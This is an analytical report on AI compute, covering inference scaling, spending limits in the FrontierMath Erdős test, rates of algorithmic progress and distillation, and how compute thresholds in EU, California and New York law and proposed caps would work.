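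At first, companies used so little RL that they could greatly increase it without adding much to total training compute. If RL adds 1% to the compute used for pretraining, ten times as much RL raises the total from 1.01 to 1.10 times the pretraining compute. Once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. A chart that xAI showed at the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 suggested that it had reached this point. In November 2025, Ord therefore expected that most further gains from this approach would have to come from longer reasoning. A developer pays for training once, but longer reasoning adds to the cost of every run. In one of Ord's comparisons, RL enabled a model to make good use of reasoning about 30 times as long as before.

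Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that much of the gain from RL comes through longer outputs, but doubts the 10,000-fold figure because Ord read it off a few points on OpenAI's charts and RL methods have probably improved since o1 and o3. ScaleRL's curve, for example, was more than twice as steep as that of GRPO, an older method. Epoch AI also estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls very roughly five- to tenfold a year. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a collection of very hard maths problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million, at roughly a third of the cost.

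Ord's exact ratio is weakly supported, since it comes mostly from one company's early reasoning models on one kind of maths test. His point about paying for every use is stronger. Falling prices help people who can wait a year, but anyone who wants the newest abilities has to pay the initial price.

### Repeated attempts and the need for a checker

If a model solves a task with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

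1 − (1 − p)^k

| Chance of success per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

A model that almost always fails can thus become fairly dependable if someone pays for enough attempts. But the attempts have to differ, since more tries don't help a model that makes the same mistake every time.

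The formula gives only the chance that at least one attempt is right. With p = 1% and 100 attempts, the model produces on average one right answer and 99 wrong ones, so a user who picks one at random is right 1% of the time, as with a single attempt. Picking the most common answer helps only if right answers match each other more often than wrong ones do.

A slightly unreliable checker isn't much help either. Suppose 1% of attempts are right, and the checker accepts all of those and 1% of the wrong ones. From 100 attempts it will accept about one right answer and one wrong one, so an accepted answer is right only about half the time. Making 1,000 attempts doesn't change that proportion. If a flaw in the checker makes it accept certain wrong answers, more attempts also produce more of those answers.

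In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and two universities, measured how much a checker adds. They let models submit answers repeatedly, and in half of the runs they told the model whether each answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of expert-level questions from many subjects, repeated submission added 25.2 percentage points with this feedback and 9.3 without it. The 9.3-point gain overstates the benefit to a user without a checker, because it counts a question as solved if any submission was right, and the user wouldn't know which submission to believe.

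*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) gives several reasons why developers of language models came to rely on inference compute later than developers of game-playing programs. One is that in many early uses of language models, checking an answer was about as hard as producing it. Developers now use the models for longer tasks in science and programming, where checking a solution is often much easier than finding one.

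Many short attempts also can't always replace a long one. *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* finds that the number of tokens an AI agent needs to succeed at a given task varies little from run to run. If a task usually takes 10 million tokens, an agent that has to stop after 1 million will almost never finish, so p is close to zero. Ten such attempts use as much compute as one full attempt but will almost never succeed. Consistent with this, McFadyen and colleagues found that splitting a budget over several shorter runs, instead of using it on one long run, worked best on plain question-answering and worst on tasks where the agent builds on its own earlier work, such as programming.

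### How a limit on working time operates

The simplest limit is a maximum number of tokens. A program stops the model when it reaches that number, and the attempt fails if the model hasn't answered by then. Some limits cover only the reasoning before a single reply. Others cover everything an agent reads and writes during a task, which can total many millions of tokens because the agent rereads its earlier work at each step. McFadyen and colleagues kept long runs going by replacing the agent's earlier work with a summary whenever the text grew past 130,000 tokens.

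A program can also make the model stop reasoning and answer. During training, Khatri and colleagues interrupted overlong reasoning by inserting the words "Okay, time is up. Let me stop thinking and formulate a final answer now." They then inserted the marker that ends the reasoning, so the model had to answer with whatever it had worked out so far. The program that ran s1, a reasoning model from 2025, could also keep the model reasoning when it was about to stop, by replacing the end marker with the word "Wait".

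Developers can instead train a model to keep to a length the user requests. L1, another model from 2025, learned this through RL that lowered an answer's score when its length missed the target. Such a model can fit its reasoning to the space available, whereas an external cut-off may interrupt a calculation. But an external cut-off works on any model, including one that ignores instructions.

For agents that work for hours, a limit in dollars is often more practical, because it can cover several copies of a model working together. The program multiplies the tokens used by their price and stops the agent when the total reaches the limit. If prices fall, the same dollar limit allows more tokens, as with the training budgets discussed earlier.

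### The Erdős test

In September 2026, Epoch AI published results from a test that limited spending on each attempt. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes the test's 68 open mathematical problems, which come from the collection of questions posed or popularised by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a website on Erdős's problems, chose the 68 for their difficulty and mathematical interest. Nobody had solved any of them by August 2026.

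The test had an unusually good checker. Models had to write a proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics, and a program then verified every step. Adamczewski and Bloom explain in *FrontierMath Erdős* that this program would accept only a proof of the exact statement, even from a model that tried to cheat. But Lean proofs can be very long. When an OpenAI model solved another Erdős problem, its proof in ordinary language took 18 pages, and the later Lean version took 1.2 million lines of code. Some attempts may therefore have failed because a model had no money left to translate a correct idea into Lean.

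Each model got one attempt at each problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, for $218 and $247. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. The spending limit was the one that mattered, since Astra needed only 15 or 16 hours for each solution and its other attempts reached $300 without a verified proof.

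Epoch AI then made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different agent designs. Across all attempts, which cost more than $220,000, Astra solved five of the 68 problems:

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

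The run with the fixed limit had cost roughly $20,000, so about 11 times the money produced two and a half times as many solutions. The average cost of a solution rose from $10,000 to more than $44,000. The $300 limit ruled out three solutions, because every successful attempt at problems 1, 548 and 571 cost at least that much. But a limit of about $620 and up to four attempts per problem would have been enough to solve all five. Another 172 attempts at 56 other problems produced no solutions. Much of the extra money was spent finding out which problems could be solved with a larger budget, since nobody could have known that beforehand.

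The comparison is rough because Epoch AI changed the agent designs as well as the budgets and tried some problems more often than others. Adamczewski and Bloom call for a systematic study of how solutions grow with the budget.

A mistake in the original run shows how hard it can be to enforce a spending limit. OpenAI hadn't published Astra's prices yet, so Epoch AI used those of GPT-5.6 Sol, which turned out to be about half as high. Attempts that seemed to stop at $300 had cost $545 to $572. Epoch AI recalculated the costs and disqualified a solution to problem 1 that had cost $405. The correction was imperfect because Astra had access to the incorrect remaining budget during the run and may have paced its work accordingly.

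Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October 2026. OpenAI, which did not have to follow Epoch AI's rules, published many of the solutions in a release of more than 700 proofs. A low score under a fixed budget is therefore a poor guide to what a better-funded group, perhaps using another model, can do.

### What agents lose with fewer tokens

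McFadyen and colleagues tested six models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, with both the token budgets that testers typically allow and much larger ones. Besides HLE and FrontierMath, their tests included TerminalBench (command-line tasks), SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) and HealthBench (medical conversations).

| Test | Typical budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain in points |
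| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| HLE | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two large gains are uncertain, with error margins of about 10 or 11 points, and the FrontierMath sample contained only 12 problems. The gains in software tests were small partly because the starting budgets were already generous. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance in the two software tests by about 25%. On HealthBench, performance levelled off within 16,000 tokens, so a user could impose a strict limit with almost no loss in performance.

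In AISI's tests of narrow hacking tasks, about 8% of the tasks were solved only when the models had at least 10 million tokens. AISI also estimates that, with 2.5 million tokens, the best recent models had an 80% chance of completing a task that would take a skilled person roughly 2 hours. With 50 million tokens, they had the same chance of completing a task of roughly 14 hours. No model with fewer than 30 million tokens completed a longer exercise, a simulated attack that would take an expert about 20 hours.

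An earlier analysis by AISI found that each doubling of the token budget in its hacking tests raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. Halving the budget would therefore lower the success rate by about the same number of points whether the budget was large or small. The loss is greatest on long tasks, because an agent needs more tokens for tasks that take a person longer. AISI estimates that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for one that takes an hour and billions for one that takes a week. Newer models also gain more from large budgets than older ones do, so a limit may hold back this year's model even if it had little effect on last year's.

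More reasoning can also make answers worse. McFadyen and colleagues cite a finding by Gema and colleagues (2025) that longer runs can hurt performance, and their own results on HealthBench include examples. Models there sometimes replaced a good answer with a worse one, so their scores dropped sharply when only the last answer counted. On SWE-Bench Pro, models that had found a correct solution kept it. McFadyen and colleagues also limited each model call to 16,000 reasoning tokens, because earlier results suggested that accuracy on HLE peaks there. Where performance has peaked, a limit on reasoning saves money and may improve the answers.

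### Trading training compute for inference compute

A developer that has reached a cap on training compute can try to make up for it by running its model for longer. The first examples of this trade came from games. Deep Blue relied on search during play, whereas AlphaGo learned enough in training to examine far fewer positions. According to Ellis-Mohr and colleagues, its successor AlphaGo Zero still played much better with search than without it. *Trading off compute in training and inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023) studies several ways of making the trade in other AI systems, such as having a model reason in writing.

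Estimates vary of how much more inference compute is needed to make up for using less training compute, but in all of them inference compute rises by more than training compute falls. Ord, drawing partly on Villalobos and Atkinson, estimates that matching a hundredfold increase in training compute takes about 1,000 times as much inference compute, or about 32 times as much for each tenfold increase.

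*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) compares the best models at different levels of training compute on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. Models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens to reach a score that models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP reached with 111,300. That is about 14 times as many, although the article gives the rate as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or about 25 times. The models also differed in age and training methods, so neither figure isolates the effect of training compute.

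Counting tokens overstates the extra compute the trade requires, because a smaller model uses less compute per token. Under the corrected Chinchilla formula, the best model for 10²⁴ FLOP of training has 96 billion parameters, less than a third of the 310 billion for 10²⁵ FLOP, so using 14 times as many tokens with the smaller model would take only a little over four times as much compute.

Developers can get more from inference compute if they plan for it before training. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) finds that a developer who expects to use repeated attempts should train a smaller model on far more text than the Chinchilla rule recommends. The smaller model does worse on each attempt, but it can make more attempts with the same inference budget.

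Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* says, however, that the trade often works only over a few orders of magnitude. Ruiloba Portilla found that scores level off after a certain number of tokens, and that models with more training compute scored higher at every token budget. Hard tasks are a particular problem for smaller models. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b used about nine times the training compute of gpt-oss-20b, and on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained about five times as much from each additional token. On an easier test, tau2-bench, the smaller model gained more. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from a mathematical model, in which extra inference beats extra training only if the task is easy enough and the system that scores the answers is good.

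Within those limits, whether the trade reduces total compute depends on how often people use the model. Suppose that the 310-billion-parameter model needs 10,000 tokens for an answer and the 96-billion-parameter model needs 140,000. The developer of the smaller model saves 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP in training but uses about 2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP more for every answer, so its total compute stays lower until the model has given more than 400 million answers. A service that handled a billion such requests a day would pass that point in less than a day. A group that needed only a few thousand answers would keep nearly all of the saving, and under a legal cap that counted only training compute, it could run its model for as long as its budget allowed.

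## How better algorithms weaken a fixed compute limit

A cap of 10²⁵ FLOP allows the same number of operations every year, but developers keep finding ways to train more capable models with them. Researchers call this algorithmic progress, and they measure it by how much the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls over time. If a result took 10²⁵ FLOP last year and takes 2.5 × 10²⁴ today, progress has been fourfold. Despite the name, the measure also counts gains from better training data.

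In one of the first measurements, Hernandez and Brown's *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, fell 44-fold in seven years. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress* notes that such results depend on the level of performance chosen. Better algorithms seem to account for little of the progress on an easy target, which early models could have reached with somewhat more compute, but for nearly all of it on a hard target, for which those models might have needed an almost unlimited amount.

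### From 3 to 60 times a year

The standard figure for language models comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which covers pretraining from 2012 to 2023. The paper modifies the Chinchilla formula so that the effective number of parameters and amount of text grow exponentially with the year of release. A newer model therefore counts as if it were larger and trained on more text. When the formula is fitted to past models, the compute needed to reach a given loss falls about threefold a year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar rate using a simpler measure. The training time needed to match GPT-2's loss fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year.

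Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated a higher rate for Epoch AI. They combined results from 38 tests into one capability score for each of 179 models, and related the score S to training compute F by

S = k ln F + b

Here k is how much the score rises with compute, and b is the quality of a developer's methods and data. Estimating k requires models of different sizes built in the same way, and only three families, all from Meta's Llama series, had enough data. Their average k was 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given score fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6. Using the Llama 3.1 family alone would have given a factor of about 20, and the full range was 1 to 50.

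The highest of these estimates is in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with AI risk. The researcher chose a series of scores on an index of ten tests, identified the models that reached each score with less training compute than any earlier model, and fitted a line to the fall in compute. The median fall was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was about 60-fold. After considering other evidence, the researcher settled on 20-fold, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

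The individual rates in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* range from about 2 to 30,000 times a year, so the exact average is unreliable. A critic in the comments said the results were skewed by two models that had used unusually large amounts of compute, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. Removing both lowered the average to 44 but left the median at 16. Errors in the compute estimates can also distort the results, because the method selects whichever model seems to have used the least compute. Developers may also have tuned newer models to the tests, and the measure ignores the extra inference compute that reasoning models use. As a check, the researcher compared two models from Alibaba's Qwen series. The newer one, released seven and a half months later, did better with about a tenth of the training compute. That corresponds to about 40 times a year, though both were among the most efficient models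 of their time.

These estimates partly measure different things. The MIRI researcher measured catch-up, meaning how quickly developers can reproduce an existing capability with less compute. Catching up is easier than going first because later developers know the capability is achievable, may have read how to achieve it, and can train on the first model's outputs. The threefold figure covers only pretraining, and Ho and colleagues looked at models that set new records. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10 times a year for all training combined, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. The threefold estimate also treats all developers at a given time as equally good, which, according to the newsletter, could make it much too high or too low.

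### How long a cut lasts

Suppose a capability takes C FLOP to train today, and a cap permits only C/r. If the required compute falls by a factor of g every year, it will be C/g^t after t years. The capped developer can reach the capability once g^t = r, which gives

t = log(r) / log(g)

| Yearly progress (g) | Source of the rate | Delay from a tenfold cut | Delay from a hundredfold cut |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
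| 3 | *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 6 | Ho and colleagues | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |
| 10 | Epoch AI's best guess | 1 year | 2 years |
| 16 | MIRI, median | 10 months | 1.7 years |
| 60 | MIRI, weighted average | 7 months | 1.1 years |

Because of the logarithm, a regulator has to square the cut to double the delay.

The formula gives the time a capped developer needs to reach what its rivals can do today, and by then the rivals will have moved on. If their training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, a capability that they reach s years from now will take 5^s times as much compute as their current one. The capped developer will reach it with a delay of

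(log r + s log 5) / log(g)

Each year of growth by the rivals therefore adds about 1.5 years to the delay if g is 3, 0.9 years if it is 6 and 0.4 years if it is 60. A developer under a constant cap keeps falling further behind, even though its own models keep improving.

The right rate depends on who has to obey the cap. A single capped developer can learn from uncapped rivals, so the catch-up rates are the relevant ones. If the cap binds everyone, no one is ahead to catch up with, and the rates of 3 to 10 times a year seem more suitable. At the lowest of these rates, effective compute (training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain) would grow threefold a year, compared with fifteenfold without the cap. On a logarithmic scale, that is about 40% of the uncapped speed.

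### Distillation

Developers can catch up especially fast by using distillation, which means training a model (the student) on the outputs of a stronger one (the teacher). In the simplest version, the student learns to imitate the teacher's written answers. A developer with fuller access can also train the student on the probability the teacher gives each possible next token, which provides more information than text that shows only the chosen token.

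DistilBERT, an early example of distillation that Epoch AI cites, kept 97% of the capability of Google's BERT model with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training compute. If algorithmic progress cut the required compute sixfold each year, a reduction that large would take about two years. The 3% figure excludes the compute used to train BERT, which served as the teacher model, as most training compute estimates do.

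If the largest training run anywhere has used 10²⁵ FLOP, distillation lets other developers get close to the result with much less compute, but it doesn't give anyone a more capable model than 10²⁵ FLOP can produce. A worldwide cap would also limit the models used as teachers, except for any larger ones trained before it took effect. But if even one developer is exempt and sells access to its model, capped developers can use that model as a teacher. Epoch AI thinks distillation may have helped the Chinese developer DeepSeek come close to OpenAI's o1 within months.

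Ho and colleagues' main estimate excludes the distilled models they could identify, but developers often don't disclose whether they used distillation. The MIRI researcher included distilled models, reasoning that future developers will have existing models to learn from. Including them is reasonable for judging a cap on one company or country, but it overstates the rate of algorithmic progress under a worldwide cap.

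### Would a cap also slow research?

All of these delays assume that algorithmic progress continues at the same speed under a cap. It might not, because researchers need compute to test new ideas. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated how much they have needed. He listed 36 pretraining innovations that went into two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and their predecessors. They include:

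- the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models;
- byte-pair encoding, a way of splitting text into tokens;
- AdamW, a procedure for adjusting a network's parameters;
- FlashAttention, a faster way to do one of the Transformer's main calculations;
- the Chinchilla scaling laws;
- several methods for dividing a training run among many chips.

For each innovation, Barnett estimated the compute used to train every model in the original paper, including those for side experiments, and added up the estimates. He got some figures from the researchers. The total for the Transformer paper was 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, all on one machine with eight chips. Nine innovations needed almost no FLOP, mostly because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation, so researchers could test them without training a whole model. Some of these nine still needed thousands of chips for a short time.

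Barnett then counted how many innovations would have fit under various caps. About half would have survived a limit equal to GPT-2's training compute, or a limit of eight H100s, a type of Nvidia chip used for AI. Counting from his full list gives these results for other limits on total FLOP:

| Limit on the compute for each innovation (FLOP) | Innovations that would have fit |
| --- | --- |
| 10²⁰ | 14 of 36 |
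| 10²¹ | 18 of 36 |
| 10²² | 24 of 36 |
| 10²³ | 29 of 36 |
| 10²⁴ | 36 of 36 |

A cap of 10²⁴ or 10²⁵ FLOP would not have ruled out any of them. The limit of eight chips would mainly have blocked methods for training on many chips at once, which a developer with eight chips has little use for. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

This may not stay true. Excluding innovations that used negligible compute, the compute used per innovation has grown about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the median will reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 2028, and a cap at that level would block about half of these innovations.

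The count could also be too low or too high. Researchers under a cap would plan their experiments more carefully and look for ideas that take little compute to test, so more innovations might survive than the table suggests. But published papers leave out failed experiments and much of the later work that confirms a method at larger scale. Barnett also had no data on the unpublished methods of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, or on training after pretraining. A commenter on *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now* thinks the missing trial and error is decisive. The commenter argues that most of these innovations would never have happened if the price of compute had stayed constant, because a shortage pushes researchers into hand-made tweaks of no lasting value. This applies Sutton's lesson to research itself. Barnett's data can't test the claim, since all of the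 innovations on his list date from a period when compute was getting cheaper.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

The list also counts every innovation equally, although some mattered far more than others. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out where the gains came from. They cite an estimate from *Algorithmic progress in language models* of a roughly 22,000-fold total gain between 2012 and 2023. They trained small language models with and without individual improvements from this period, and found that most saved less than half of the compute. Measured separately, the savings multiply to a factor of 21.7, but all the improvements together reduced compute only 7.9-fold.

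Much of the rest may come from methods whose benefit grows with compute. Suppose reducible loss falls as C^(−p) with an old method and as C^(−q) with a new one, where C is training compute and q is larger than p. The efficiency gain from switching then grows as C^(1 − p/q). If q is twice p, for example, a thousand times more compute makes the gain about 32 times larger.

Gundlach and colleagues found in experiments that the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time, grew from 7.9-fold at an easy target to 29-fold at a harder one. They extrapolated that at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a typical 2023 budget, the switch from LSTMs to Transformers was worth a factor of 352. The later move from Kaplan's advice on model size to Chinchilla's, which also matters more at scale, was worth a factor of 3.7, and everything else they counted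 was worth about 2.6. Multiplied together, these factors give a total of roughly 3,360, and the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, total progress might be only 20-fold.

An innovation can take little compute to invent but need a lot to produce large gains. The experiments in the Transformer paper would have fit under a cap of 10²⁰ FLOP, but developers limited to that amount would have gained much less from the result. A cap could also keep researchers from noticing such methods, since they may bring little improvement, or even reduce performance, in small experiments.

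Measured algorithmic progress can also continue without new ideas. In one calculation by Gundlach and colleagues, the advantage of a modern Transformer over an LSTM grows by 63% a year only because developers keep training larger models. Measured against an ordinary Transformer, the same models show no growth in efficiency. A constant compute cap would stop this kind of progress. If such progress accounted for half of the threefold annual efficiency gain on a logarithmic scale, efficiency under a cap would grow about 1.7-fold a year, and better algorithms would take 4.2 years instead of 2.1 to offset a tenfold cut in compute.

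The evidence for this is suggestive but thin. The largest networks in the experiments had fewer than 30 million parameters, so the figures for 2023 extend the trend by at least four orders of magnitude. When the estimated slopes were varied modestly, the two large-scale changes still accounted for most of the total, but the slopes might be different at larger scale. *Algorithmic progress in language models* had found little sign that slopes changed over time. Epoch AI also points out that capabilities have recently improved without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is the more likely reason. Developers under a cap could keep making gains from better data, unless those gains also occur mainly in large models.

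### Can researchers replace experiments?

If a cap makes experiments scarce, a laboratory can hire more researchers to design each one better. How well this works depends on what economists call the elasticity of substitution, σ. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, model effective research effort as

R = (wK^ρ + (1 − w)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

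where K is research compute, L is researchers' labour and w is the weight on compute. When σ is above 1, labour can stand in for compute fairly well. When it is below 1, a fixed amount of compute puts a ceiling on research effort, no matter how many people work on it. With equal weights and equal starting amounts, ten times the labour raises research effort 4.6-fold if σ is 2.58. If σ is 0.5 the increase is 1.8-fold and could never exceed twofold, and if σ is zero there is no increase.

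Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the choices OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek made between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over this period, and the companies used far more of it per employee. This evidence puts σ at about 2.58, which would make labour and compute good substitutes.

But a useful experiment may have to be nearly as large as the models a company is building. Whitfill and Wu therefore made a second estimate, dividing research compute by training compute to get the number of near-frontier experiments a company could afford. Such experiments became more expensive relative to researchers' pay because training runs grew so quickly. In this estimate, σ was −0.10, which is not statistically different from zero, so extra researchers would contribute nothing without extra experiments.

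The data are too weak to choose between the two. There are only 27 observations, one per company and year, and the headcounts include staff who do no research. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that research compute was always a third of training compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate, that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs. A wrong ratio would matter little if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

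A cap's effect depends heavily on whether it applies to single training runs or to all the compute a company uses. A limit on single runs does not restrict the company's other research compute. In the second model, it could even help research, because near-frontier experiments need less compute when the frontier models are smaller. A limit on total compute would directly reduce the number of experiments, and if σ is close to zero, hiring more researchers could not make up for the loss.

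### When AI does the research

AI systems may soon provide much of the research labour. Better algorithms produce more capable models, which then help to find still better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues ask when this loop would make progress speed up by itself, with no growth in training compute or human staff. In their model, this happens when the product of three quantities exceeds 1:

- the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, which they put at about 1 because both have roughly tripled each year;
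- the proportional rise in research productivity from a one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score built with the method of Ho and colleagues;
- the number of points gained when the logarithm of algorithmic efficiency rises by 1, about 6.5.

Progress would therefore sustain its own acceleration if each extra point made research at least 15% more productive, since 1/6.5 is about 0.15. Cunningham and colleagues estimate from reports of how much AI helps engineers that the figure has been around 9% since coding agents appeared, and has been rising.

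This result depends heavily on the rate of algorithmic progress. If progress were tenfold a year, Epoch AI's best guess, rather than threefold, the first quantity would be about 2.1 and the threshold would drop to roughly 7%, below the 9% estimate. Epoch AI still considers a runaway acceleration less likely than not, because the gains attributed to research effort in models of this kind may have come from larger training runs.

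A shortage of compute for experiments could also slow the loop. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), which models AI labour replacing human labour in research, leaves out this constraint but acknowledges that it could be a bottleneck. If it is, a limit on total research compute would slow progress even after AI systems had replaced all human researchers. If AI labour can replace experiments, the same limit would have much less effect, and a cap on training compute could cause shorter delays than any in the table above.

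## Compute thresholds in law, proposed caps and how they would be enforced

The European Union, California and New York have passed laws that use training compute, measured in FLOP, to decide which AI developers must assess risks, publish documents or report incidents. None of these laws forbids a training run, however large. Caps that would forbid large runs exist only as proposals. A cap would be much harder to enforce than a threshold, since developers have more reason to hide a forbidden run than one they only have to report.

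### Three laws with compute thresholds

| Law | Threshold (FLOP) | Status in late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | In force |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total (European Commission, *Article 51*, as of July 2026). Such a model counts as posing systemic risk. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists the extra duties that follow, which include assessing and reducing the risk and reporting serious incidents. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, and it can change the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve. A group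 of researchers has recommended raising the threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP and reviewing it regularly.

The EU also uses a lower threshold to help decide which models are general-purpose. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) puts it at 10²³ FLOP, for models that generate language, images or video and can do a wide range of tasks. Models above or below this threshold may be exceptions.

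California's compute threshold is ten times higher than the EU's main one. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that the compute total includes fine-tuning, RL and other material changes after the original training run. Developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks and must report certain safety incidents, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). An analysis of the bill for the California State Assembly shows that the main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, while those that only cross the compute threshold have lighter duties.

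New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and signed amendments in March 2026 that brought it close to California's SB 53. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final act covers the same models as SB 53, whereas the original version also required compute costs above $100 million. The final act keeps a duty to report incidents within 72 hours but drops third-party audits. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the amendments also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

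The duties in these laws are probably too light to keep developers below the thresholds. The most advanced models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train in 2025, so a $1 million fine is less than 1% of the cost of training one. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 had passed the EU's threshold by March 2023, before the AI Act became law, and that GPT-4.5 and Grok 4 passed the American threshold in 2025.

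A US executive order of October 2023 also set a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, and it required reports on large computing clusters. The next administration revoked the order in January 2025. Ansari thinks the order showed that officials can administer such reporting, although nobody tested how accurate the reports would be if companies tried to deceive the officials. The EU also relies on the figures developers report and has no independent technical means of checking them.

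### The case for and against counting FLOP

Ansari summarises the case that Sastry, Heim and other policy researchers developed for regulating compute. Large training runs need big buildings and a lot of electricity, so outsiders can detect them. Governments can use export controls and licences to keep people from getting advanced chips. Compute is also easy to express as a number, unlike the quality of a dataset or an algorithm.

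Few companies can supply the necessary hardware. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips in them. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to produce those chips. A government or treaty body could therefore track new chips from the handful of factories that make them.

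Regulators can also apply a compute limit before a model exists. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) adds that tests of finished models can miss dangers nobody thought to test for.

The best-known critic is Sara Hooker, who argued in 2024 that compute thresholds are shortsighted. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, gives her main reasons. The relationship between training compute and risk is unstable, and more compute doesn't always mean more risk. Thresholds also ignore what people do with a model after training. Pistillo and Villalobos made the criticism more concrete in 2025 with four ways for a developer to get a highly capable model while staying below a threshold:

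- fine-tune a smaller model that has already gone through pretraining;
- reuse parts of existing models;
- expand an existing model into a larger one;
- use more inference compute than would normally be efficient.

Careful counting can partly address the first three. California includes later training in its total, and the EU's rule refers to cumulative compute. Distillation is harder to count because the usual estimates leave out the compute that went into the teacher model. Training totals don't include extra inference compute. Ansari suggests that a capability that normally needs 10²⁶ FLOP of training might need only 10²⁴ if the model reasons for longer or makes repeated attempts. That is possible for some tasks, but by Ord's estimate it would take about 1,000 times as much inference compute.

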